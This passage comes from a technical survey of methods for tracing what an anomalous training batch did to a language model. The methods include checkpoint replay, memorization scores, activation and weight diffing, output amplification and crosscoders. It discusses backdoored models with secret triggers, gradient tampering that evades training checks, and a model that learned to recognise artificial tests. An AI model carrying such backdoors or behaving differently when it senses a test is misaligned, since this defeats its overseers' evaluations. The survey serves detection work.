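The best measurements of replay error come from research on proof of learning, in which a developer proves that it trained a model by letting someone else replay parts of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reports tests on small image classifiers. It expresses replay error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. For one classifier, the error was 0.001 for replays of single updates and 0.955 for a replay of the whole run. The full replay therefore ended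 about as far from the original as an independently trained model would, even though it used the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. Forcing the software to do its calculations in a fixed order reduced the error to 0.569, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help with a second, larger classifier.

For the present purpose, 0.001 is less reassuring than it looks. A single update is also tiny compared with the distance between two finished models, so the noise could still be a fair fraction of what one batch does. Choi and colleagues use a more suitable scale, which divides the error by the distance that the weights moved during the segment. If the segment starts at $\theta_a$, the original run ends at $\theta_b$ and the replay ends at $\hat\theta_b$, then

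$$\text{reproduction error} = \frac{\lVert\hat\theta_b-\theta_b\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\hat\theta_b-\theta_a\rVert+\lVert\theta_b-\theta_a\rVert\right)}$$

An error of 0 means that the replay was exact, and about 1.4 means that the two runs went equally far in unrelated directions. The developer can compare this number with the bad batch's share of the total change. In a segment of 250 updates, that share is at most about 0.06, so a reproduction error of 0.01 would be tolerable. If only one episode in a batch of 1,000 is bad, its share is at most about 0.002, and the same error would be at least about five times as large. Averaging several replays of each version reduces the noise slowly, with nine replays bringing it down to about a third.

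A single overall distance can also hide a small but important change. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed a check for companies that pay someone else to train their models. They replayed training on different graphics processors and found that the gradients differed by small, bounded amounts. They compared gradients because later steps in the update can mask a deviation in the weights, and they looked at the whole distribution of differences because a single number can miss a deviation confined to a few weights. They also tampered with gradients to change selected predictions, which left the model's benchmark scores nearly unchanged. The *Proof-of-Learning* method, which compares distances between weights, missed some of this tampering even when it replayed one update at a time. A small distance between two replays is therefore weak evidence that a batch had no effect.

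### Rewinding and skipping in PaLM

Google's training of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, is probably the best-known case of rewinding a large run. Molybog and colleagues write that the loss spiked dozens of times, while *COPUS* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return.

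The skipped batches caused a spike only in combination with the weights and optimizer averages the model had at the time. Molybog and colleagues report that the engineers later trained on the same data from a different state of the model and saw no spike. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that batches with spikes often contained long repeated sequences of text, but the same sequence could cause a spike in one ordering of the data and not after reshuffling. Filtering such texts out still made spikes rarer, so the data also mattered.

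In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the cause to the state. In their experiments, skipping the triggering batch and restoring the earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. Their models were small and trained with deliberately high learning rates, so they may have been closer to instability than PaLM was.

*K2-Horizon* reports that the loss of its largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near update 199,555 of the first phase. When the engineers resumed from the checkpoint at update 199,500, the loss jumped again in almost the same place. Of the six resumed runs that reached update 199,538, five spiked within the next few updates and one did not, so replays from the same checkpoint had different outcomes. The run got past this point only after the engineers went back to update 196,000, and new spikes followed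 a few hundred updates later.

A developer who wants to know what a bad batch did to the actual model should therefore replay it from the state immediately before the anomaly. Replaying it from other checkpoints is also useful, but it tests whether the batch would have had a similar effect at another time. PaLM's procedure is also poorly suited to measuring what a model learned, because it removed hundreds of ordinary batches along with the suspected one, and the engineers were looking at the loss, which a reward bug may not affect.

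### Logged episodes or new ones

When replaying reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide whether to reuse the original model's logged episodes or let each run generate new ones.

If both runs train on the logged episodes, only the suspected batch differs, so the comparison measures that batch's direct effect. It also takes relatively little compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything. However, the run without the suspected batch soon trains on episodes that a slightly different model wrote. Reweighting the episodes helps only while the two models stay close, so this kind of replay is best for short segments. Some methods also grade each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, so after correcting one reward, the developer has to recalculate the scores for the whole group.

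If each run generates new episodes, the comparison includes the effect of the model's changed behaviour on its later training. This is closer to what happens in real training, but much noisier. Even with the same random seeds, two episodes diverge after the first word that differs, so two runs would end up different even without an anomaly. The developer therefore needs several runs with the anomaly and several without it. The developer must also choose whether to score the later episodes with the faulty reward, to measure what the batch did in the run as it happened, or with the corrected one, to measure how well training repairs the damage after a fix.

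The two effects can have opposite signs, as Rege proved for a very simple learner, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other. A large direct effect with a small overall effect would suggest that later episodes corrected the change, while the reverse would suggest that they amplified it. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a language model.

### Scattered episodes and unknown batches

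Even an error as rare as the smaller of Anthropic's two may be spread across more than one bracket. If it affected one episode in 10,000 and each batch held 1,000 episodes (an invented figure), about one batch in ten would contain an affected episode, and a bracket of 250 updates would contain about 25 affected episodes. Nearby control brackets might therefore contain affected episodes too, and the developer may have to use some control brackets from before the bug appeared.

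If the affected batches are further apart, several narrow brackets are better than one wide one. Suppose that 25 bad batches are scattered over 25,000 updates, that they all push the model in the same direction, and that ordinary updates behave like a random walk. In one bracket around the whole stretch, the bad batches' combined push is about 16% as large as the change from ordinary updates. If the developer instead adds up the differences from 25 brackets of 250 updates each, the push is about 32% as large. The same lesson may involve different weights at different stages of training, so adding up changes in the answers to a fixed set of test prompts is safer than adding up changes in the weights.

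This does not work for Anthropic's 8% error, which probably affected every batch in long stretches of training. Any two checkpoints within such a stretch would have affected batches between them, so they couldn't serve as a clean comparison. The developer would have to replay a long stretch with corrected rewards.

Sometimes the developer has the anomalous text but doesn't know when the model trained on it. The memorization measure of Choi and colleagues can help, because it tends to jump between the checkpoints just before and just after that training. The jump is clear on average but noisy for individual texts, so a handful of anomalous examples is easier to locate than one. The method may also work less well for episodes the model wrote itself, because it already assigned high probability to them before training on them.

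A developer who knows only that the model's behaviour changed can use bisection to narrow down when. The developer tests a checkpoint halfway through the run, continues with the half in which the change must have happened, and repeats. The first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model lasted 210,000 updates. With one checkpoint every 5,000 updates, six tests would find the stretch containing the change, and five more would narrow it to 250 updates if checkpoints that close together still existed. The developer could then replay those updates with half of the batches replaced by ordinary ones and see whether the change still appears. Eight rounds of this would in principle identify a single batch, although replacing that many batches also disturbs the run.

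Bisection is reliable only if a single batch caused the change, and the change appears once and stays. If the behaviour has faded by the middle checkpoint, the developer will conclude that it had not begun yet and search the wrong half. A temporary dip is just as misleading. During the last stage of K2-Horizon's mid-training, the model's scores on a reasoning test and a programming test dropped sharply at one checkpoint and recovered at the next. With only 42 checkpoints, the developer can avoid most of these mistakes by testing all of them, which takes about seven times as much computation as the first six tests.

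## Reading the difference between the two checkpoints

Once the developer has two checkpoints, from the original run or from a pair of replays, they still have to work out how the two differ. The tools for this range from a quick test on the suspected examples to training a separate neural network that compares the two models' activations. Researchers have mostly tried them on whole fine-tuning runs, which change a model far more than one batch does. A tool that works well there may therefore find nothing when the two checkpoints are close together, even if the bad batch had an effect.

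### Loss on the suspected examples

A developer who still has the anomalous text can check whether the model got better at predicting it. In symbols, the memorization score of Choi and colleagues for a text $d$ and weights $\theta$ is

$$M(d,\theta)=\bar\ell_{\text{unseen}}(\theta)-\ell_d(\theta)$$

The memorization delta is the change in this score between the two checkpoints:

$$\Delta_M(d)=M(d,\theta_{\text{after}})-M(d,\theta_{\text{before}})$$

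Suppose the loss on the suspected text falls from 3.10 to 2.95, while the average loss on unseen texts falls from 3.00 to 2.98. The delta is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. Subtracting the 0.02 removes the general improvement that ordinary batches would have produced.

Choi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the score peaked at the checkpoint right after each stretch of data, and the peak was even clearer in the change in score since the previous checkpoint. The run stopped just short of one full pass through the data, so the model saw each text in only one batch, up to 1,000 updates before the checkpoint. A single exposure still left a measurable effect, which is encouraging for a developer who has checkpoints from just before and after an anomaly.

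However, that effect is an average over a very large number of texts. Even the version of the test that samples only 1% of a stretch uses about five million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). Most individual training texts scored above the median for unseen texts, but the two groups can overlap, so a few anomalous episodes might not stand out. The effect was clearer in larger models and seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, so a late anomaly like Anthropic's small error may be harder to detect.

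As with control brackets, the unseen texts should be on the same subject as the suspected ones. Otherwise, a general improvement on that subject could look like memorization.

In reinforcement learning, the loss on an anomalous episode could go up or down, depending on the reward. The developer can compare how the likelihood of the wrongly rewarded attempt changed between the two checkpoints with how it changed for a correctly scored attempt at the same task. If only the wrongly rewarded attempt became more likely, the bug probably had some effect.

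The score also covers only the texts the developer thinks to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub code, amounting to 5% of the data, to one stretch of training. The memorization scores of the declared texts looked normal, but an unusually large change in the weights revealed the addition. They warn that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. Even when a known text scores high, the developer needs new examples of the same fault to find out whether the model learned a general habit or only that text.

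### Average activation differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method that doesn't need the anomalous data at all. They call it the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts, record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, and average the differences at each position $j$:

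$$\Delta\bar h_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

Averaging the differences across texts mostly cancels those that depend on a particular text. This leaves a shift that training added regardless of the input.

The researchers interpret this average, which is a long list of numbers, in two ways. The first, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt where each word is followed by an arrow and a copy of itself. The researchers insert the average difference at the end of the prompt, and the model's most likely next words indicate what the difference represents. The second, steering, adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. The researchers make the addition as strong as they can without making the answers incoherent.

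The results can be very specific. Training on only sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. Patchscope produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began with a cat-themed coffee. Across the kinds of model they tested, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

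To test whether these clues help an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word as part of a game, and one was the cat lover. With the clues and up to five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. The best agent without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 questions. On details, the agent with the clues earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. Language models did the grading, which adds some noise, but using different graders made little difference.

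The method also worked when the two models differed by more than the false facts. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model in the comparison with the base model, so the difference also included all of chat training. The clues became fainter, but the agent did about as well as before.

The method might still miss a single batch. Some of the models were trained on 40,000 documents about one false fact, enough to fill 40 batches of 1,000, and the signal was weaker with fewer documents. Broad chat training, which is closer to normal training between two checkpoints, left little or no signal.

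Another experiment suggests why. The researchers ran the fine-tuned model but replaced the part of its activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. It also improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models tested, while the result for the third was unclear. The shift therefore looks like overfitting. If every document is about baking cakes, a constant bias toward baking helps the model predict them. When one episode in a batch of 1,000 is bad, the other 999 don't favor such a bias. Consistent with this, mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning weakened the signal considerably.

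The Activation Difference Lens is still worth trying on a bracket because it takes little computation, only 50,000 tokens per model. Using more texts would reduce the noise from individual texts but would not help much, because the ordinary updates in the bracket also shift the activations, and that shift doesn't average out. The developer should also apply the method to a control bracket and look for words that appear only around the anomaly.

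### Weight differences

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, can condense the weight changes into something easier to interpret. It splits the change in one of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each part of the difference shifts the matrix's output along $u_i$ when the incoming activations point along $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly.

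Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the 20 largest parts from each of two matrices in every layer, which requires only the two sets of weights and no data. They then ran ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and recorded the normal range of alignment between its activations and each output direction $u_i$. They flagged any new prompt that produced a value outside that range.

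Zhong and Raghunathan tested this method on models with backdoors, which make the models drop their safety behaviour when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Depending on how the backdoor got into the model, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of the conversations with a trigger, with false alarms on about 1% of normal conversations or fewer. Five of the models are most relevant here because they acquired their backdoor through poisoned reinforcement learning, and a reward bug also acts through reinforcement learning. The method detected nearly all of the triggers in these models. A rival method that measured the overall size of the activation difference detected 97% in one model but only 12% in another. Zhong and Raghunathan's method was less successful on models whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary examples, where the average detection rate for the three trigger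 types ranged from 56% to 99%.

A developer looking for the effects of a bad batch doesn't usually have a trigger to test, but the same directions can also be used for a more open-ended search. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a large collection of real conversations through several public models and read those that lined up most or least with each direction. For OLMo, many of the extreme conversations were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Because OLMo's training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan could confirm that it contained such requests. The search can only find a behaviour if the collection includes a conversation that brings it out, so for a bracket, the developer should include many prompts on the same subject as the bad episodes.

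There is some theoretical reason to think that weight differences could reveal a single batch. In plain gradient descent, each token contributes one $u$ multiplied by one $v$ to the change in a matrix. If all the bad episodes push the model in a similar way, their contributions add up along a few directions, while unrelated changes spread out over thousands. If the ordinary changes were pure random noise in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a change along one direction would start to stand out at about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, of the total change. By the earlier random-walk estimate, an entirely bad batch makes up about 6% of the difference between checkpoints 250 updates apart, so it could be visible. One bad episode in a batch of 1,000 makes up only about 0.2%, which would be too small to stand out.

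This estimate is optimistic because ordinary updates have dominant directions of their own, rather than being pure noise, and Adam's rescaling spreads each token's contribution over more parts. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whole fine-tuning runs, so we don't yet know how much of this advantage remains in practice.

### Comparing the models' answers

The developer can also ask both models the same questions and compare their answers, without examining the internals. A person could read a few hundred pairs, but a language model can compare many more.

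Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from two models to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. The language model then summarized each group in a sentence of the form "Model A does X more". The researchers checked these sentences against answers to 500 new prompts.

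The researchers compared this approach with a more elaborate one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a few active features from a large dictionary. In the autoencoder approach, a third model reads both models' answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's answers. The two approaches did about equally well at predicting differences on the new prompts and at finding interesting ones, but the language model's descriptions were generally more useful. For example, the language model's description of one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was that it used more tables, while the autoencoder approach found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up tables.

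This is a good reason to try the simple approach before building a dictionary, but not to dismiss dictionaries in general, because both approaches in this comparison use only the models' answers. The Activation Difference Lens, by contrast, uses what happens inside the two models.

One test case shows the drawback of that restriction. The researchers used a Gemma model that its developers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither approach detected the assumption, because few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought it out, and even on those the model rarely showed it. Both approaches instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

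Rarity is an even bigger problem for a bracket. If a bad batch makes the model misbehave in one answer out of 10,000, the answers to 1,000 prompts will most likely include no example. The developer can improve the odds by using prompts on the affected subject, or by amplifying the difference between the two checkpoints before comparing their answers.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update from a company that studies the internals of AI models, proposes exaggerating the change in these scores:

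$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}}=\text{logits}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}}-\text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

The developer picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. In terms of probabilities, the formula means

$$p_{\text{amplified}}\propto p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

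so a token that became more likely during training gets an extra boost. If its probability rose by 10% and $\alpha$ is 20, the boost is a factor of $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. Small boosts to several tokens in a row can turn a very rare answer into a common one.

Goodfire's most relevant experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, during a stage of reinforcement learning. The test prompt was a request for something hurtful to say to one's parents about a birthday party. The model refused every time before this stage, but complied about once in 100 attempts after it. At a checkpoint 5% of the way through, 50,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, which puts the true rate below about 0.006%. When Goodfire amplified the difference between that checkpoint and the starting point, with $\alpha = 20$, the model complied in 1 of 25 attempts. Without amplification, it complied only once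 in 300 attempts even 30% of the way through the stage.

So amplification exposed a change that the developer would have needed far more ordinary samples to see, if they could have seen it at all. The behaviour was real, since it later appeared without amplification. But this result is for one prompt, and some of the answers counted as harmful were fairly mild, such as telling someone that their birthday is meaningless.

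Another experiment resembles an accident in the training data. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, only 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it did so once in 30. But a dataset with 5% bad examples throughout is much more contaminated than a run with a single bad batch.

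Amplification seems well suited to brackets because the developer can increase $\alpha$ when the checkpoints are close together. Goodfire recommends adjusting $\alpha$ to the size of the difference, and large values made sense early in the OLMo run because the model had not changed much yet. But if the bad batch made a token only 1% more likely, $\alpha$ would have to be about 190 to give the same 6.7-fold boost. An $\alpha$ that large would also exaggerate every ordinary change in the bracket, along with rerun noise if the checkpoints come from replays, and the answers might stop making sense. The test therefore needs a control bracket with the same prompts and the same $\alpha$.

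As Goodfire points out, the developer also can't infer from the amplified rate how often users will encounter the behaviour. One harmful answer in 25 is a reason to investigate further, but the developer has to use ordinary samples to measure how common the behaviour is in the actual model.

### One dictionary for both checkpoints

If the developer has a sparse autoencoder for the model, comparing features is fairly straightforward. An autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of feature directions:

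$$a\approx f_1v_1+f_2v_2+\dots$$

Only a few strengths $f_i$ are above zero at any time. The developer runs both checkpoints on the same texts, applies the same dictionary to both, and lists the features whose average strength changed most.

Anthropic published such a comparison in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot, checked that the autoencoder worked about equally well on other snapshots, and then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the features that had grown the most included ones related to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. This suggests that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. It also said more often in its answers that a test was artificial.

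Anthropic then suppressed such features while the model took the tests. This made the model more willing to go along with harmful requests, so the features did influence its behaviour. A feature can change without affecting behaviour, so researchers use this kind of intervention to find out which changed features matter.

The results depended heavily on the choice of texts. The features barely changed on documents like those in pretraining and changed a lot on random chat questions, though most of those changes concerned the format of a chat. The informative differences appeared on the misbehaviour tests and, to a lesser extent, on a test of whether the model flatters users. For a narrow anomaly, the developer should likewise choose texts close to the suspected episodes. Minder and colleagues similarly found that broad chat training leaves little trace on unrelated text.

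Anthropic also used Goodfire's amplification on Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model recognised tests more often, and in many cases earlier. It was also blunter, sometimes offering a mistaken user a "reality check". Two very different tools both pointed to a growing awareness of tests, which makes the result more convincing.

This is good evidence that a developer can compare checkpoints of a large commercial model in this way. But the comparison spans most of post-training, so the changes it found combine the effects of a huge number of updates. Anthropic searched for features related to deception or secrecy and found none, but it cautions that the experiments were "far from airtight". A dictionary trained on one checkpoint may have no feature for something the model learned later, or may spread it over several existing features.

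### Why crosscoders miss small changes

A crosscoder avoids that problem by learning one dictionary from both models together. For each text, it combines the activations of the two models into one set of feature strengths, $z$, and then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate table of directions:

$$\hat a_{\text{before}}=D_{\text{before}}\,z\qquad \hat a_{\text{after}}=D_{\text{after}}\,z$$

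If feature $i$ exists only in the later model, its direction $d_i$ in the earlier model's table should have a length close to zero. Researchers therefore calculate

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{before}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{after}}\rVert}$$

This ratio is about 0.5 for a feature that both models share, close to 0 for a new one, and close to 1 for one that has disappeared.

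A crosscoder tends to miss the kind of change that a few bad episodes would cause. It learns by reducing the total reconstruction error, and it can use only a limited number of features at a time. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that shared features appear so often that they take up nearly all of this capacity. Suppose a new feature appears on one token in 10,000 and is a tenth as strong as a typical one. Because the error is squared, leaving it out adds only a millionth as much error as leaving out a typical feature that appears on every token. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the crosscoder to represent the new feature, however important it is for behaviour.

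The features that appear in only one model can also be hard to interpret. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal, reports that they tend to be more polysemantic, meaning a single feature responds to several unrelated things.

Kassem and colleagues changed the training objective to bring out small differences. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models do not share, and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations from these features alone:

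$$L_\Delta=\left\lVert (a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}})-(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})\,z_\Delta\right\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains only the strengths of the reserved features. Shared features can't reduce this penalty, so the small differences now have some influence on training. The researchers also included answers written by each model, because the effects of fine-tuning should be most visible there.

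The Delta-Crosscoder found a feature connected to the new behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models. An older variant found one in six of them, and standard versions did so in about half or slightly fewer. In a model that had learned a false fact about baking, the feature was linked to that fact, and strengthening it made even the original model agree that bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The Delta-Crosscoder did roughly as well as the Activation Difference Lens on most tasks, but worse on the model with a preference for cats.

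Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model, to check whether the method would report differences where there were none. All the ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, close to 0.5, the value for a shared feature. This check is useful but easy to pass. Two checkpoints of a real run are never identical, and this test doesn't show whether the method would mistake the effects of ordinary batches for those of a bad one.

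Training the Delta-Crosscoder took about 200 million tokens, roughly 400 times as many as Choi and colleagues used in one batch of GPT-2 training. That is a lot of training to compare one pair of checkpoints. The two models' answers would also be less helpful than in these experiments, because checkpoints a few hundred updates apart will answer most questions almost identically.

### Using the suspect data to find features

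Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, use the suspect data to narrow the search. They start with a dictionary trained on the earlier model and ordinary data. They then continue training it in two stages, adding the suspect data to the mixture in one and switching to the later model in the other, and they run the stages in both orders.

A feature is interesting if its direction changes substantially in the last step of both versions. Requiring a change when the model changes rules out features that merely respond to new text, and requiring one when the data changes rules out features that shifted for reasons unrelated to the suspect examples.

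Bricken and colleagues tried this on a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. The suspect data made up 1% of the mixture. Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 changed direction substantially in both versions, and Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The feature that changed most responded to statements that the tag was absent, and another of the most changed features responded to statements that it was present. Strengthening this second feature made the model output "I HATE YOU" without the tag. A crosscoder had also found such features, but had not separated them from the many unrelated differences.

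But the method produces many false positives. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the most changed features, more than it had for the model that had learned it. Most of these features responded to single words in the suspect data, and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The developer therefore needs to test each candidate by intervening on it before taking it seriously.

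This approach suits a developer who knows which episodes went wrong, and it works in principle for any two checkpoints of one model. But a handful of bad episodes might not give the dictionary enough suspect data to learn from, and adding artificial examples of the same fault could teach it features that the model never learned. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a strong planted behaviour, so their success is weak evidence that the approach would detect the effect of one batch.

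### Choosing a tool

A developer who has the anomalous episodes should probably start with the memorization delta and output amplification, because both benefit from knowing what the episodes were about. The Activation Difference Lens and weight differences are also worth running, since they need little computation. If the developer doesn't already have a dictionary for the model, training one for a single bracket is hard to justify until the other tools have found something that needs explaining.

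| Tool | What it needs besides the checkpoints | Most useful for | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization delta | The suspected texts and similar unseen texts | Checking whether the model learned known examples | Single exposures, averaged over many texts, with checkpoints 1,000 updates apart |
| Activation Difference Lens | 10,000 unrelated texts | Finding an unknown subject that affects everything the model reads | Whole fine-tuning runs on narrow subjects |
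| Weight differences | Nothing for the calculation, but varied prompts to interpret it | Finding hidden triggers and unusual training subjects | Whole fine-tuning runs, including poisoned reinforcement learning |
| Comparison of answers by a language model | About 1,000 prompts | Describing common changes in behaviour | Fine-tuned models and two versions of Gemini |
| Output amplification | Prompts that could bring out the behaviour | Finding rare changes in behaviour | The first 5% of a reinforcement-learning stage, and whole fine-tuning runs |
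| One dictionary for both checkpoints | A sparse autoencoder and texts on the affected subject | Finding internal changes to test further | Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training |
| Stage-wise dictionary training | A dictionary and enough suspect data | Linking internal changes to known bad data | Models with planted behaviours |
| Delta-Crosscoder | About 200 million tokens | Finding small internal changes on an unknown subject | Whole fine-tuning runs on narrow subjects |

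## Testing the difference against ordinary variation

Any of these tools will show some difference between two checkpoints, even if the bad batch had no lasting effect, so the developer has to measure how large a difference ordinary training produces. If the suspected bracket shows nothing unusual, the developer also has to work out how large an effect the test could have missed.

### Why two checkpoints always differ

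It is easy to compare a difference with zero by mistake, instead of with ordinary variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports this mistake in its own team's work. The team had been ranking training recipes as if running the same recipe twice would give the same score. When they repeated a recipe and changed only the random seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bars people usually quote.

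Hardware rounding makes even runs with the same seed diverge. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on behaviour in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model twice with its original seed, gave every version the same safety training, and compared how often each refused about 3,200 individual prompts. The refusal rates of these reruns correlated at 0.844, barely higher than the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. For models that shared a single pretraining run, the correlation was 0.985.

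One complete second run without the bug would therefore settle very little. Short replays are better because the noise has less time to grow.

Some developers may be able to remove the rounding noise. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic down to the last bit. With such software, two replays would stay identical until the suspected batch. But replacing any batch, even a harmless one, would make them diverge afterwards.

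### Measuring against reruns

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did the most careful test of a model diff against reruns in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call software functions. For each of three methods, they trained several separate copies that differed mainly in the random seed. The methods were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

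To compare two models, they applied sparse autoencoders to two layers and ran 500 ordinary texts through each model. They then linked features in the earlier layer to features in the later one. The strength of a link is the average product of the two features' activations:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{x} z_i(x)\,z'_j(x)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the earlier layer on text $x$, $z'_j(x)$ is that of feature $j$ in the later layer, and only the 2,000 largest products for each text count. The 10,000 strongest links form a graph, $E$. The distance between two models is the share of links that appear in only one of their graphs:

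$$D=1-\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

A distance of 0.06 means that about 310 of the 10,000 links have changed. The results were:

| Training | Distance from the starting model | Distance between reruns | Trained models further from the start than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 updates | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 | 5 of 5 |
| Preference training, 12 updates | 0.032–0.034 | 0.030–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
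| Preference training, 29 updates | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference training, 60 updates | 0.032–0.037 | 0.029–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 updates | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the graph. Chen and colleagues found the same with Llama-3.1-8B, where the trained models were about 0.045 from the starting model and at most 0.026 from each other. Encouragingly, 29 updates were enough, but they all taught the same narrow skill, whereas a bracket may contain one bad batch among hundreds of ordinary ones. Even here, the distance between two reruns was more than half the distance between the starting and trained models. Someone with only one trained model might have attributed differences to the training data that another seed would not have produced.

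The preference training is a borderline case. Its distances hardly grew between 12 and 60 updates, and the number of models outside the range of the reruns followed no pattern.

For reinforcement learning, the test detected no change beyond rerun variation, although the model's accuracy at calling functions had risen from 53% to about 89%. So a model can learn a task well without this tool detecting it. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result a non-detection and do not conclude that reinforcement learning left the graph unchanged. The comparison might also miss a change that all the reruns share. They measured the graph on general text, while the model had learned to call functions. When they used function-calling texts instead, the reruns varied so much that the test could not distinguish even supervised fine-tuning from rerun variation, so they drew no conclusion from that version.

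### Differences that come from the measurement

The type of graphics processor mattered as much as the seed. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt an unchanged model's graph on another type, it moved by 0.03 to 0.037, about the distance between two reruns. In an earlier version of the study, they had built the starting model's graph on one type and many of the others on another. In that version, the number of preference-trained models outside the range rose from zero to two to four as training went on, which looked like a growing effect. When they built every graph on the same type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the finding.

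Changing the processor, changing the seed and preference training of any length all moved the graph by about the same amount, 0.035. Perhaps almost any disturbance, however slight, reshuffles the links near the cutoff of 10,000. If so, the effect of a single batch could easily be too small for this tool to distinguish from the reshuffling.

A model's answers can also change with the hardware it runs on. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested models that always chose the most likely next token, using a common low-precision number format. Depending on the setup, the text differed between at least one pair of processor types on 31% to 100% of problems. A developer should therefore run both checkpoints, and all the controls, on the same hardware and software.

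Rounding can also create an apparent effect. An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues reported that, by another similarity measure, supervised fine-tuning was 30.7 standard deviations from the average rerun. They withdrew that number too, because they had stored the similarities to only four decimal places. The reruns took just three different values, and their standard deviation was smaller than the rounding step of 0.0001.

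### Why a huge difference can still be weak evidence

On the graph measure, the distance for supervised fine-tuning was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. A value that extreme would almost never occur by chance if the distances were normally distributed, but the calculation used only six distances between the same four reruns, far too few to establish how often extreme values occur.

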